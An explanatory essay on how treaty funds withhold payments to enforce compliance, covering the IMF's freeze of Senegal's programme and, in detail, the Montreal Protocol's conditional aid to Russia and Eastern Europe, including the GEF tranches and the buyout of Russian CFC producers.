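# Withholding fund disbursements to enforce treaties

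## What does it mean for a treaty to withhold payments?

Some treaties pay states to do what they have promised. The money may cover the cost of closing a chemical factory or help a government through a financial crisis. It usually comes in instalments, so whoever runs the fund can stop paying when a state breaks its commitments. Lawyers call this conditionality, meaning that payment depends on what the recipient does. Withholding payment is one of the few penalties available to international bodies, which have no police and can seldom take a state to court without its consent.

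Senegal is a recent example. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which a 1945 treaty created to lend to governments in difficulty, had a $1.8 billion programme with the country when officials discovered that the previous administration had misreported its borrowing. The IMF froze the programme and puts the undisclosed debt at more than $11 billion, as Reuters reported in *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026). In the summer of 2025 it was still asking for more data and for agreement on remedies, according to The Sun's *IMF delays Senegal debt misreporting case resolution for weeks*. IMF staff and the government agreed on the terms of a new $2.2 billion loan in September 2026. By mid-November the IMF's board had still not approved it because the IMF first wanted a finished budget framework, a resolution of the hidden-debt issues and financing from other partners, as Ncube reported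 in *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (2026).

### Four ways to hold money back

"Withholding" can mean several different acts, some of which hurt the recipient much more than others. Suppose a fund promises a state $100 million in five equal tranches (separately released instalments of a grant or loan) and discovers a breach after paying two.

If the fund delays the next tranche by a year and then resumes, the state still receives all its money. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, waiting a year for $20 million costs about $1 million, though the delay will do far more harm to a government that needs the cash this month to pay its creditors. If the fund cancels everything it has not yet paid, the state loses $60 million. If it demands the return of the $40 million already paid, that is a clawback. If the fund had refused eligibility at the start, the state would have received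 none of the $100 million.

Refusing countries eligibility for funds mainly gives them a reason to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, has a Multilateral Fund that pays only developing countries its parties have designated. Former communist states mostly had to turn to a separate body, the Global Environment Facility (GEF). As Werksman explains in *Compliance and Transition* (1996), the GEF would pay for ozone projects only in countries that had ratified both the Protocol and its 1990 amendments.

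Delay is the mildest of the four and often has nothing to do with punishment, though from outside a slow project can look like a deliberate penalty. A United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) report to the Protocol's parties describes countries whose projects had run so late that they requested several tranches at a single meeting. The Multilateral Fund's executive committee told them to submit revised plans.

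Funds tend to cancel grants and claw back money in response to fraud. The Global Fund, a public-private partnership that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, announced both in *Global Fund Suspends Two Malaria Grants, Terminates TB Grant To Mali*. It stopped the grants and said that, as a rule, it demands the return of stolen money. To decide how much to demand, its secretariat weighs the fund's legal right to recover money, the loss to the programme and "relevant business and political implications". A clawback is therefore partly a negotiation, and a fund that threatens one has to recover money from a government that has probably spent it.

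A fine has the same drawback, since somebody has to collect it. Withholding a payment requires no collection, because the money never leaves the fund. Trade sanctions restrict what firms may buy and sell, and they usually cost the countries that impose them something too. A treaty body can combine these tools, as the ozone treaty's parties did in 1995 when they limited Russia's exports and recommended aid for it in the same decision.

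Donors sometimes refuse to pay into a fund, which is different from a fund withholding payments from recipients. GFAN (2025), a network of campaigners for the Global Fund, reported that the United States had not paid the last tranche of its pledge. The Multilateral Fund also had unpaid contributions in its early years. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, counted $119 million outstanding, 22 per cent of the agreed contributions, and noted that the United States regarded its contributions as voluntary while most other donors considered theirs binding. A donor's arrears do not punish a recipient's breach, but they weaken the fund's threat to withhold payments, because it has less money to pay out.

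### Why states break treaties

Whether the loss of money changes anything depends on why states break their promises in the first place. Scholars have given two competing answers.

In *On Compliance* (1993), later expanded into the book *The New Sovereignty*, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that deliberate cheating is rare. They attributed most breaches to vague treaty language, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, and the time that economic change takes. Lack of means matters most for payments. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must change what power stations and drivers do, which requires laws, inspectors and a budget. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs. A group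 of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

On this managerial view, the remedy for non-compliance is assistance, clearer rules and more openness. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also thought a treaty can survive a fair amount of non-compliance, much as most American communities tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the speed limit. They acknowledged that no evidence could verify their assumption that states generally tend to comply, and adopted it because it was useful.

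Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states do mostly comply with treaties, but that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary. They compared states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose treaties that are easy to comply with. The need for enforcement depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating, so we can't infer from high compliance with shallow treaties whether states would comply with deep ones.

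In one model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts. The only punishment is to suspend the deal. With interest at 5 per cent, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to hold both sides to a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and the deepest cut that even a permanent breakdown can sustain is about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the penalty must make the cheater lose at least as much as it would gain by cheating, regardless of how much the cheating harms others.

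Downs and colleagues support this enforcement view with the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge, but operators widely ignored it. New rules then required owners to fit separate ballast tanks, and almost all of them did so, despite the expense. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. But a tank is also much easier to inspect than a discharge at sea, so detection improved at the same time as the penalty increased, and the case does not show how much each contributed to compliance. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, shifting prices and domestic political change have increased compliance more than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

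The disagreement is sharpest over secret breaches. Chayes and Chayes held that a high chance of discovery deters by itself, because violators who expect to be exposed expect to gain less. Downs and colleagues answered that discovery matters only because of the reaction it provokes. They cited Japan, which built warships well above their announced size under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

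### Where conditional money fits

Conditional payments fit both theories. They give a country the means to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would want, and the prospect of losing them is a penalty of the kind Downs and colleagues call for. In April 2013, the Multilateral Fund gave $95 million to China, then the world's largest producer of HCFCs, a later family of ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant* (2013), the fund pays in exchange for verified annual cuts in production.

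Victor's study of the ozone treaty's first years shows both effects. Grants that paid developing countries to gather data improved reporting more than any questioning by the treaty's committee. Where grants were not enough, the parties decided in 1994 to cut off funding to countries that failed to supply their baseline figures. By the end of 1995 they had threatened to do so once, against Mauritania, with almost immediate results. This is encouraging but modest, since submitting figures is much easier than closing a factory.

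The two roles can also conflict. Stopping payments to a government that lacks the means to comply takes away the money it needs to do so, but continuing to pay a government that is cheating rewards it. The fund often has to decide before it knows why the government isn't complying.

The threat of withholding a payment gives a state a reason to comply only to the extent that the state values the payment more than what it must spend to earn it. Environmental funds typically pay the extra cost of complying. If closing a factory costs a state $10 million and the fund pays exactly $10 million, the state is no worse off keeping the factory open, because it loses the grant but avoids the expense.

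### The legal basis

A treaty body that stops a payment is withdrawing a benefit the treaty granted, which is legally much simpler than seizing a state's property. In 1992 the Montreal Protocol's parties adopted a list of responses to non-compliance. They may offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, including those concerning its financial mechanism. A committee of ten parties makes recommendations, and the full Meeting of the Parties decides. Under the list, suspension is subject to the general law of treaties, which lets parties suspend an agreement in whole or in part after a material breach.

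The IMF's founding treaty gives its governing body the power to interpret the text. In 1952, that body used this power to decide that the IMF could make lending depend on a borrower's economic performance. The GEF is not part of the Montreal Protocol, but its own rules require the endorsement of the Protocol's compliance committee for ozone funding to any country under review.

Withholding payments can't penalize a state that receives nothing from the treaty's fund. Governments also write the rules knowing that they might later break them. Victor found that parties unsure of meeting the ozone limits were reluctant to accept a stronger procedure, and Downs and colleagues describe trade negotiators who keep penalties low enough for their governments to bear if they break the rules in a recession.

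### Scarcity rent as a source of money

Most treaty funds depend on donors, who may not pay. A treaty that limits global production of something could raise money from the limit itself.

Suppose factories can make a product for $20 a unit, competition keeps the price at $20, and buyers purchase 10 million units a year. A treaty then caps output at 6 million, and buyers competing for the smaller supply push the price up to $50. Each unit still costs $20 to make, so the cap accounts for the other $30. That $30 is the scarcity rent, which totals $180 million a year. If governments give production permits away, the manufacturers keep the rent. If an international body auctions the permits, it collects most of the rent and can pay it out to states in installments, subject to conditions.

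A cap on AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems, would have the same effect as long as demand exceeded the cap. Chip companies with few rivals may already charge well above cost, so only the further price rise caused by the cap would count as scarcity rent. This money does not have to match the cost of any project, so a state could lose a real surplus if its payments were withheld.

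But the cap that funds the reward also makes cheating more profitable, because smugglers can earn the same rent. In the example, anyone who can make the product illegally for $20 can sell it for $50. Victor reported that the Montreal Protocol had made some ozone-depleting chemicals as valuable as illegal drugs, and that US customs officers had found false papers that listed new chemicals as recycled.

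A fund cannot withhold money for a breach that nobody has found, and by the time someone finds it, the penalty may fall on the wrong government. In Senegal, the IMF missed the hidden debt even though it was monitoring the country. According to Africanews' *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme* (2026), the accusation of concealment came in 2024 from a new government, formerly in opposition, that had just won power. The freeze therefore fell on the people who had exposed the problem, after those they accused had left office. When does the prospect of losing money change what a government does, especially if it thinks it can act in secret?

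## How did the ozone treaty use aid against Russian and Eastern European non-compliance?

In 1995 five formerly communist countries warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that they might miss its main deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia, by far the biggest producer among them, wanted up to five more years. The parties did not grant an extension, but they recommended aid and limited Russia's exports. They asked funders to pay the aid only if Russia settled any open questions with the treaty's compliance committee. The money belonged to a separate body, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), so the plan depended on whether the GEF would wait for the committee's opinion.

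### A deadline Russia could not meet

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to end almost all consumption of CFCs and of two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, by 1 January 1996. The Soviet Union had joined in 1988 on the same terms as Western industrial states. When it broke up, Russia inherited most of its obligations and most of its chemical industry. Factories in Russia had made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances the Soviet Union produced in 1990.

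Russia also took on new duties in January 1992, weeks after the Soviet collapse, when it ratified the London Amendment. That amendment, negotiated in 1990, covered more chemicals and obliged industrialised members to pay into the Multilateral Fund. The parties set the 1996 deadline at a later meeting in Copenhagen. Russia had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, and amendments bind only the countries that ratify them. But the deadline was an adjustment, which speeds up cuts in chemicals already under control and automatically binds every party, including Russia.

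Russia met its targets through 1995 because its economy had collapsed, and Werksman notes that the Russian government admitted this. Once the deadline arrived, Russia would have to hold down industrial output, import expensive substitutes or break the treaty. Its choice also mattered to at least 20 other countries with economies in transition (formerly communist states moving to a market economy), because Russia supplied them with ozone-depleting substances.

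### The non-compliance procedure

The Protocol's negotiators had expected breaches but ran out of time to decide how to handle them. Victor recounts that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the 1987 talks, which some Europeans saw as a tactic to clutter the agenda. The negotiators settled for a short article that left the matter to later meetings. A group of lawyers chaired by Patrick Széll of the United Kingdom then drafted an interim procedure, which the parties adopted in 1990. Some governments, led by Norway, wanted a tougher one, and the final version followed in 1992.

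A non-compliance case goes first to the treaty's ten-party Implementation Committee. Another party or the treaty's Secretariat can bring the case, or a country can report itself if it finds that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. The Committee looks for an "amicable solution" before it sends its recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties.

The parties' 1992 list has three responses to non-compliance: assistance, a caution, and the suspension of rights, which can include the right to trade in controlled chemicals. Before 1995 nobody had brought a formal case, and the treaty's Implementation Committee had spent most of its time trying to obtain missing statistics.

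### How a request for more time became a compliance case

Russia first raised the problem in October 1994. In May 1995 it made a statement at a working group of the parties on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. According to Victor, the five planned to take their request for a five-year grace period straight to the Meeting of the Parties, where the outcome would have depended more on politics.

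UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) describes the committee's August meeting, where it decided to treat the joint statement and a letter from the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, as together amounting to a self-report of non-compliance. Russia had not called them that, but it protested little, and its officials kept attending meetings.

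Treating the request for a grace period as a self-report shifted the discussion from whether to relax the rule to how each country would return to compliance. Committee members observed that nothing in the Protocol let them extend one party's deadline, and they left any such decision to the full Meeting. They also split the joint statement into five separate cases, so Russia could no longer negotiate as the head of a bloc.

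Russia was the only one of the five that had not reported its data. Its delegate explained that the figures were scattered among agencies, and that officials could only estimate imports and exports because there had been no strict controls on borders inside the former Soviet Union. The Committee called a recent Russian decree a first step but an insufficient basis for a recommendation. It asked for production and consumption figures and a schedule for compliance, and warned that its recommendations might include limits on trade.

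A panel of technical experts forecast that Russia, Belarus and Ukraine would phase out ozone-depleting chemicals about four years late, and Bulgaria and Poland about two years late. The panel also considered the option of giving no help, which it thought might even speed up the phase-out because companies that depended on the chemicals would go bankrupt. But thousands of people would lose their jobs, and the parties to the treaty had supported other countries in difficulty.

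Russia backed its request with several legal arguments. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol. Werksman points out that this was true only of the original text, since Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment. Russia also called the Soviet collapse a case of force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that makes performing a treaty impossible. A related doctrine excuses states after a fundamental change of circumstances. Werksman found legal opinion too divided to say whether either doctrine would have excused Russia, and nobody in the procedure examined them in detail. He concluded that Russia used these arguments to win sympathy and had no plan to leave the treaty.

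Russia's better argument was about fairness, since the 1992 climate and biodiversity treaties gave countries in transition some flexibility and the older ozone treaty gave them none. Russia proposed a special status for such countries, but the other parties largely ignored the idea.

Russia could have withdrawn from the Protocol after a period of notice. Werksman suggests that it stayed because countries outside the Protocol faced trade bans, because it would have lost a potentially lucrative market in developing countries, and because its weak economy depended on the goodwill of Western governments. These pressures all existed before any fund attached a condition to its money, so aid alone cannot explain why Russia cooperated.

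### Decision VII/18

The Committee met again on 27 November 1995, a week before the parties gathered in Vienna. UNEP's attendance list shows that Russia and Bulgaria were among its members that year. Belarus and Ukraine agreed to the Committee's terms. Russia accepted most of them but objected to two paragraphs on monitoring and trade, and the Committee sent its draft to Vienna without Russia's full agreement.

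The parties adopted it, with changes, as Decision VII/18. They noted that Russia had complied in 1995 and said they expected it to be in breach in 1996. With the deadline still weeks away, they made no formal finding of non-compliance. They also did not set a new deadline. They recorded Russia's promise to supply more information, including on the "gradual achievement" of its phase-out plan. In Werksman's reading, they accepted that Russia would be in breach for some years but did not give Russia, or any later party, a legal right to extra time.

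The parties recommended that funders consider giving Russia aid, in consultation with the Implementation Committee and the treaty's secretariats. Russia had to submit annual reports on its progress, with details of its trade. If any questions arose about the reports or Russia's actions, UNEP's *Decision VII/18* made the money "contingent on the settlement of those problems with the Implementation Committee".

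That condition was broad, because almost any unanswered question could trigger it, and rather vague, because the parties did not define what would count as a settlement or how long a payment could be delayed. It was also only a recommendation to funders outside the treaty, whose money the parties did not control and so could not withhold.

The export limits were even vaguer. The Committee's draft would have let Russia export only to industrialised parties within the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics. Developing countries wanted a stricter ban. The Protocol let industrialised countries keep producing up to 15 per cent of their baseline after the phase-out to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, and Werksman describes several of the governments pressing for the stricter ban as Russia's competitors in that market. But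 Malaysia said the developing countries wanted to stop buyers from re-exporting Russian chemicals.

The final text "allows" Russia to export to industrialised parties in the CIS and requires it to prevent re-exports from there to any other party. It does not explicitly ban sales to other industrialised countries, although allowing sales to one group implies such a ban. It mentions sales to developing countries only in listing what Russia must report. Victor and Werksman both call the text ambiguous, and Werksman adds that one could doubt whether the parties had imposed any ban. If they did, they must have relied on item C of their list, suspending part of Russia's right to trade before it had missed the phase-out deadline.

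The Committee's president, the Austrian diplomat Hugo Schally, explained that profits from exports were encouraging Russia to keep producing, which threatened its chances of financial help. Victor reports that Russia planned to recover and recycle old chemicals and sell them abroad for hard currency. Aid had to compete with this income, so cutting the income made a given amount of aid more persuasive. Some of the trade was also illegal. Werksman cites a Worldwatch Institute estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount that the EU could legally manufacture that year.

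### Consensus minus one

The argument peaked in the closing session on 7 December, according to UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). The Russian delegate called the two paragraphs discriminatory sanctions against a country that had kept its obligations for five years. He said the parties should follow the list of responses in order, starting with assistance, then issuing a caution, and only then suspending rights (item C), but were going straight to suspension. He asked for a vote and said Russia would study the decision's implications for its future policy on the Protocol.

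Brazil's delegate asked about the rules, and the Secretariat answered that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt a decision by consensus and record the objection in the report. Australia supported this, and the meeting adopted the decision without a vote. Russia replied that the decision amounted to a revision of the treaty and could lead to further non-compliance.

Werksman calls overriding a lone objector "consensus minus one" and thinks the practice may matter more than the content of the decision. The parties had done this only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation about the legal status of the Multilateral Fund, and never to a country whose own conduct was at issue. A state that can veto the decision to penalise it has little to fear from the penalty, and the world trade system had needed decades to remove that kind of veto. The practice would not have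 applied if Belarus and Ukraine had joined Russia in objecting, but the Committee had already reached separate agreements with both.

### How the GEF made the condition work

The GEF's governing Council had 32 members, one of whom represented a group of countries headed by Russia. The Council divided its aid to Russia into three installments and attached conditions to each.

The Global Environment Facility's Council approved the first tranche of aid to Russia in May 1995, seven months before the Vienna decision. The grant provided $8.6 million to replace CFC propellants with hydrocarbons, and the recipient enterprise would add $5.6 million. The project would cut Russia's CFC consumption by 10.5 per cent of its 1992 level. The Council approved the grant on the understanding that Russia would present its national phase-out programme to the parties and tell them how it planned to deal with its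 unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund.

The Council then stopped approving new ozone projects. Werksman attributes this mainly to developing countries' concerns, rather than to a wish to penalize Russia for its coming breach. Developing countries feared that former communist states would quickly use up the GEF's money while failing to pay into the fund reserved for developing countries. The Council wanted to revisit its rules on which countries could receive money before it went further. The pause therefore provides little evidence of how Russia would have reacted to a simple penalty for missing the deadline.

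The pause gave the Implementation Committee leverage. A representative of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) told the Committee that the GEF was waiting for the Committee's advice on the quality of Russia's submissions. Victor concludes that none of the countries came forward entirely voluntarily, since they needed the money and the GEF wanted the Committee to approve their plans.

Russia was due to send the Committee extra information by the end of January 1996, but its environment minister's letter was dated 26 February. He explained that Moscow had not received the official record of the Vienna meeting until 27 January in English and 5 February in Russian. Russia had no representative at most of the Committee's March meeting in Geneva. A diplomat from its local mission arrived near the end and said he had nothing to add, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under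 the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996).

At that meeting the World Bank, which managed the Russian project for the GEF, said the Council would consider a second tranche of $35 million in April. The Bank expected GEF projects in Russia to reach $60 million by the end of the year, about $16 million more than the first two tranches combined, and it expected Russia to raise another $40 million itself. The Bank's representative added that it would be very helpful if the Committee, the treaty's compliance body, viewed Russia's efforts positively.

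Committee members asked Russia seven questions. They wanted its production and consumption figures for 1986 and later years, and an explanation of the "required production" in its plans, including how much it intended to export and to which countries. They asked for details of its trade in recycled chemicals, a list of its recycling plants, and the restrictions it was considering on exports of products containing the chemicals. They also asked about an inventory of stocks and any aid from sources other than the GEF.

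After a closed session, the Committee recorded that Russia was in breach for 1996 but had taken "important steps" towards compliance. It recommended that the Global Environment Facility (GEF) speed up aid for projects already proposed and make only aid for future projects conditional on Russia's answers.

The GEF Council was stricter than this advice. It approved the second tranche on condition that the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, first confirmed to the GEF's chief executive that Russia had answered the questions satisfactorily. A later Committee document from UNEP shows that the environment minister sent his answers on 31 May. The Committee had already asked for the same information by August, so we can't tell how much the $35 million sped up his reply. The sequence fits Victor's view that Russia reported data because economic and political pressure was added to public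 questioning.

To meet this condition and receive the second tranche, Russia had to provide information but did not have to close a factory. The World Bank monitored the work itself, and its *Russian Federation Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* combines a progress report with an appraisal of the second tranche. The Committee could not be sure that Russia's answers were true. Victor found that many observers privately doubted Russia's figures but had no independent way to check them.

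More fundamentally, the technical panel thought Russia would still have an interest in making and using the old chemicals, because it had no factories for the substitutes. Building them would cost more than the GEF was likely to provide.

### Unpaid contributions and the question of leniency

Russia was supposed to donate to the Multilateral Fund, but by April 1996 it owed more than $54 million. It asked to be temporarily released from this duty, arguing that it was "now poorer than many of those whom [it] is required to help". The argument had some merit, since by some calculations Russia had a lower income per person than Brazil, which could receive money from the fund. But Russia was also lobbying at the time to join the OECD, the club of richer nations.

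To developing countries this looked like special treatment. Russia was failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund, which served them, while drawing on another fund that they also used. The World Bank expected Russia to receive $60 million, slightly more than it owed the Multilateral Fund. In Vienna one delegate argued that a deliberate refusal to contribute should go through the non-compliance procedure, just as a failure to report data did. The delegate asked the parties to review the Committee's mandate for the sake of fairness.

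The parties took no formal decision on Russia's debt. Decision VII/18 does not mention it, although the matching decision on Belarus notes that the country would try to settle its contributions. At the same meeting, the parties endorsed Russia as a member of the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee for 1996, in one of the seven seats for countries that contribute to the fund.

Setting Russia's debt aside made practical sense because it preserved the value of the aid. If the GEF had insisted on full payment first, Russia would have had to pay $54 million to receive $60 million. The net gain of about $6 million would hardly have been enough to pay for converting its industry.

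Russia thought the parties were being harsh. Unlike developing countries, it did not have years of extra time before its phase-out or access to the fund, and it faced new export limits. This complaint and the opposite one, that the parties were too lenient, were both reasonable, because the parties were lenient about Russia's dues and deadline but strict about its trade.

### From conditions to a caution, 1996 to 1998

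In 1996 the parties formally found Russia in non-compliance but noted considerable progress. Under UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, they kept the condition on aid and widened it, so that payments would depend on "further developments with regard to non-compliance" as well as on settling questions with the Committee. Russia promised to report its 1996 trade by February 1997, naming suppliers and recipients and saying whether the chemicals were new or recycled.

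Some of the countries named in Russia's figures sent clarifications about their own side of the trade, which allowed a modest cross-check. The parties thanked them in 1997, in a decision that also showed how Russia had read the disputed export limits. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, from July 1996 Russia stopped exporting to any party outside the CIS except developing countries. It had therefore kept the market that its competitors wanted to close. The parties did not object. They expected Russia to be in breach again in 1997, but recommended that funders, especially the GEF, continue to look favourably on its projects. They did not repeat the earlier sentence making payment conditional.

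By 1998 Russia had a plan with deadlines, and donors were preparing to pay it to close its factories. The parties based their next decision on that plan. Russia committed to consuming no more than 6,280 ODP tonnes of the main CFCs in 1999 (ODP tonnes are weighted by how much ozone a substance destroys relative to CFC-11). It would stop producing these CFCs, as well as the halons used in fire extinguishers, by 1 June 2000. As long as Russia met such commitments and its reports showed falling imports and consumption, the other parties would treat it like a party in good standing and it should continue to receive aid.

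The parties also cautioned Russia under item B. If it missed its targets, they would consider measures under item C, possibly including trade action to cut off the supply of CFCs and halons, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*. Russia had wanted a caution before any sanctions, but this one came three years after the export limits. It did make the terms clearer. In 1995, payment had depended on settling whatever questions the Committee might ask. Russia now had numerical targets and deadlines, which officials can judge more easily than the adequacy of a letter.

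### The neighbours

In Vienna, the parties adopted a separate decision on each of the five countries. They imposed the heaviest terms on the country with the most production and trade.

| Country | Outlook for 1996 | Export limits | Aid contingent on the Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Likely to comply | None | No |
| Bulgaria | Possible breach | None | No |
| Belarus | Possible breach | No sales to industrialised countries outside the CIS, by agreement | Yes |
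| Ukraine | Possible breach | Same as Belarus | Yes |
| Russia | Expected breach | Ambiguous, adopted over its objection | Yes |

Bulgaria made none of the chemicals and was already taking the required steps, so the Committee agreed on the text for Bulgaria without delay. Poland told the Committee that it would probably comply, although some doubt remained about the supply of substitutes. It asked for an exemption for 100 tonnes of one CFC in 1996, warning that thousands of people would otherwise have to throw away their refrigerators. The United States and Canada opposed the exemption, and the parties refused it.

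The Committee understood that neither Belarus nor Ukraine produced controlled substances, so accepting export limits seemed a small concession. But Ukraine later reported making more than 1,400 tonnes of methyl bromide, a controlled pesticide, in 1995, after reporting none for 1991. Its delegate blamed careless record-keeping by other agencies and said the plant was old. A condition based on reported figures can easily miss a factory that government statisticians have left out.

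The GEF required recipients to have ratified the London Amendment, which was the first obstacle for the smaller countries. Latvia and Lithuania reported difficulties in December 1995, but neither had completed ratification, so the GEF would pay for planning but not for investment. The Committee recommended aid for Lithuania on the same terms as for Belarus and Ukraine, with payment conditional on settling any questions. Estonia had also written, but it had not joined the Protocol, and the Committee declined to consider its case.

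UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1998) describes the results three years later. Latvia had joined the London Amendment, and the GEF said projects there could begin in January 1999. Estonia had supplied all the information the Committee wanted but remained ineligible because it had not ratified the amendment. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan asked the GEF about assistance but could get none because they were not parties to the Protocol.

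But former Soviet republics also had reasons not to join the Protocol. Committee members noted in 1996 that a republic would be in breach as soon as it became a party, and would owe larger contributions than some members of the European Community. Experts sent questionnaires about ratification to five CIS countries and got two replies. They suspected that environment ministries were too weak to push ratification through, and that the officials responsible did not realise money was available, in which case the offer of aid could not have influenced them.

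GEF funding was evidently tied less closely to the Committee's opinion for small consumers of ozone-depleting substances in Central Asia and the Caucasus than it had been for Russia. The Secretariat thought Azerbaijan's plan lacked specific targets and an adequate path to a full phase-out, yet the GEF Council had approved a project there a few months earlier. Uzbekistan sent nobody to the Committee's 1998 meeting, while the UN Development Programme was ready to start work on a project there.

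The Committee was firmer about deadlines. Lithuania, which sat on the Committee, wanted to keep using one CFC to service refrigerators until 2005. Ukraine wanted to use CFCs for the same purpose until 2010, though its 1995 plan had not included this. One member feared that other countries would seek similar extensions, and the Committee recommended rejecting both requests. It told the two countries to recover and recycle more CFCs and to import used material.

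Belarus tested the condition on aid most directly. By November 1998 it had still not supplied interim targets despite repeated inquiries, and two members of the Committee expressed serious concern. They reminded its delegate that aid depended on satisfactory progress and a detailed plan. Belarus also wanted more money to replace old refrigeration equipment on its farms, which it had found leaked more than 60 tonnes of CFCs a year. Replacement would cost $7 million, of which Belarus could pay half. The GEF replied that it normally gave each country a single package covering every sector, and that this request was exceptional. The World Bank expected to finish its two existing projects in Belarus by July 1999. The GEF expected to complete all its current Eastern European projects by 2000, which would leave no tranches to withhold.

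## Did the conditional money end ozone-depleting production in Russia and Eastern Europe?

Russia's chemical plants stopped making CFCs and halons at the end of 2000, and foreign donors paid them to close for good. The payments helped finish the phase-out, but most of the fall in production and use came earlier, when Soviet industry collapsed. The rest of the region had little production left to end. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009), Russia was the only one of 18 recipient countries still making these chemicals when the GEF began to pay, although that overlooks Ukraine's production of methyl bromide. Grants to Russia's neighbours went to firms that used the chemicals.

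### What the $60 million bought

The $60 million that the GEF approved for Russia in 1996 at first covered only firms that filled aerosol cans or built refrigerators, not the plants that supplied them with CFCs. A typical grant paid for an aerosol factory's new filling lines for hydrocarbon propellants, and for the storage tanks and fire protection that flammable gas requires. Arnest, an aerosol maker in the North Caucasus, received $5.6 million, added $11 million of its own and stopped using CFCs in 1998. It later found customers in Western Europe, according to the World Bank's completion report on the grant, *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004).

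Because the money came in tranches, the Bank could drop or shrink projects as firms' prospects changed. It cancelled a grant to Birusa, once Russia's largest refrigerator maker, which had almost stopped production. Sibiar, an aerosol maker in Novosibirsk, could not show that it had the funds for its own share of an $18.6 million project, of which the GEF was to pay $13.1 million. According to the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), its request for the third tranche, the Bank scaled the project down and gave the firm until 1 August 1999 to make real progress. Sibiar finished the smaller conversion with $5.5 million in grant money. It did so under a specific threat to withhold funds, but the Bank had also made its task easier.

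By the time the project closed in June 2004, the GEF had spent $52.4 million on it. Firms had added $24.3 million and the Russian government nothing. About $7.7 million went unspent, which the World Bank blamed mainly on the Ministry of Natural Resources. Between 2001 and 2003 the ministry took so long over routine approvals that the money lapsed, even though the Bank extended the closing date several times and sixteen more projects had already won approval. The Bank also faulted its own design, which paid for so much staff and expert help that the government could withdraw its own.

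A government that lets $7.7 million lapse is probably not worried about losing it. Withholding payment is a weak threat when the people who want the money don't control the outcome. Here, the money would have gone to repair firms and other small users, while the officials who had to sign the papers had little to gain.

One firm, the western Siberian drug maker Altaivitaminy, kept using CFCs after receiving about $820,000 to convert its medical sprays. It installed the new machines after long delays, did not meet its own financial commitments, and told the Bank that it would continue with CFCs for the time being. The Bank considered at least part of the grant ineligible and thus recoverable, but its claim was against the Russian government, which had signed the grant agreement, rather than the firm. The Bank had already paid for the machines, so it had no further payment to withhold. In 2009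 the GEF Evaluation Office reported that a Russian drug maker with project equipment, evidently the same one, was still making inhalers with CFCs.

### Paying factories to close

Grants to users could not end CFC use while CFCs remained cheap. Stinol, a refrigerator maker in Lipetsk, did not need a grant for new equipment because its modern plant could already run on substitutes. It still used 286 tonnes of CFCs in 1998, well over half the total for Russian household refrigerators, because they cost less. According to the World Bank, Stinol planned to switch only when Russian CFC production ended.

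The Bank therefore set up a separate fund, the Special Initiative for ODS Production Closure, to buy out the producers. It cost $26.2 million, of which the GEF paid $7.8 million and donor governments most of the rest. Seven enterprises took part, including Halogen in Perm and two large plants in Volgograd. Together they could make about 140,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year. The Bank estimated that Russia had nearly half of the world's CFC capacity outside the industrialised countries that already complied with the Protocol.

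The donors agreed on the terms in Moscow in October 1998. Each of the seven enterprises had to prepare a closure plan for independent experts to review. The plan set aside $24.7 million for compensation. Each enterprise would receive 30 per cent of its share once all seven had signed grant agreements. The other 70 per cent, about $17 million in total, would follow only after independent verification of permanent closure at all seven. The government also had to ban production by law before the grant could take effect. Russia gave up its right to keep making the chemicals for developing countries.

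Making every firm wait for the slowest plant protected the donors against paying one producer to close while another took over its customers. It also let one firm hold up the other six.

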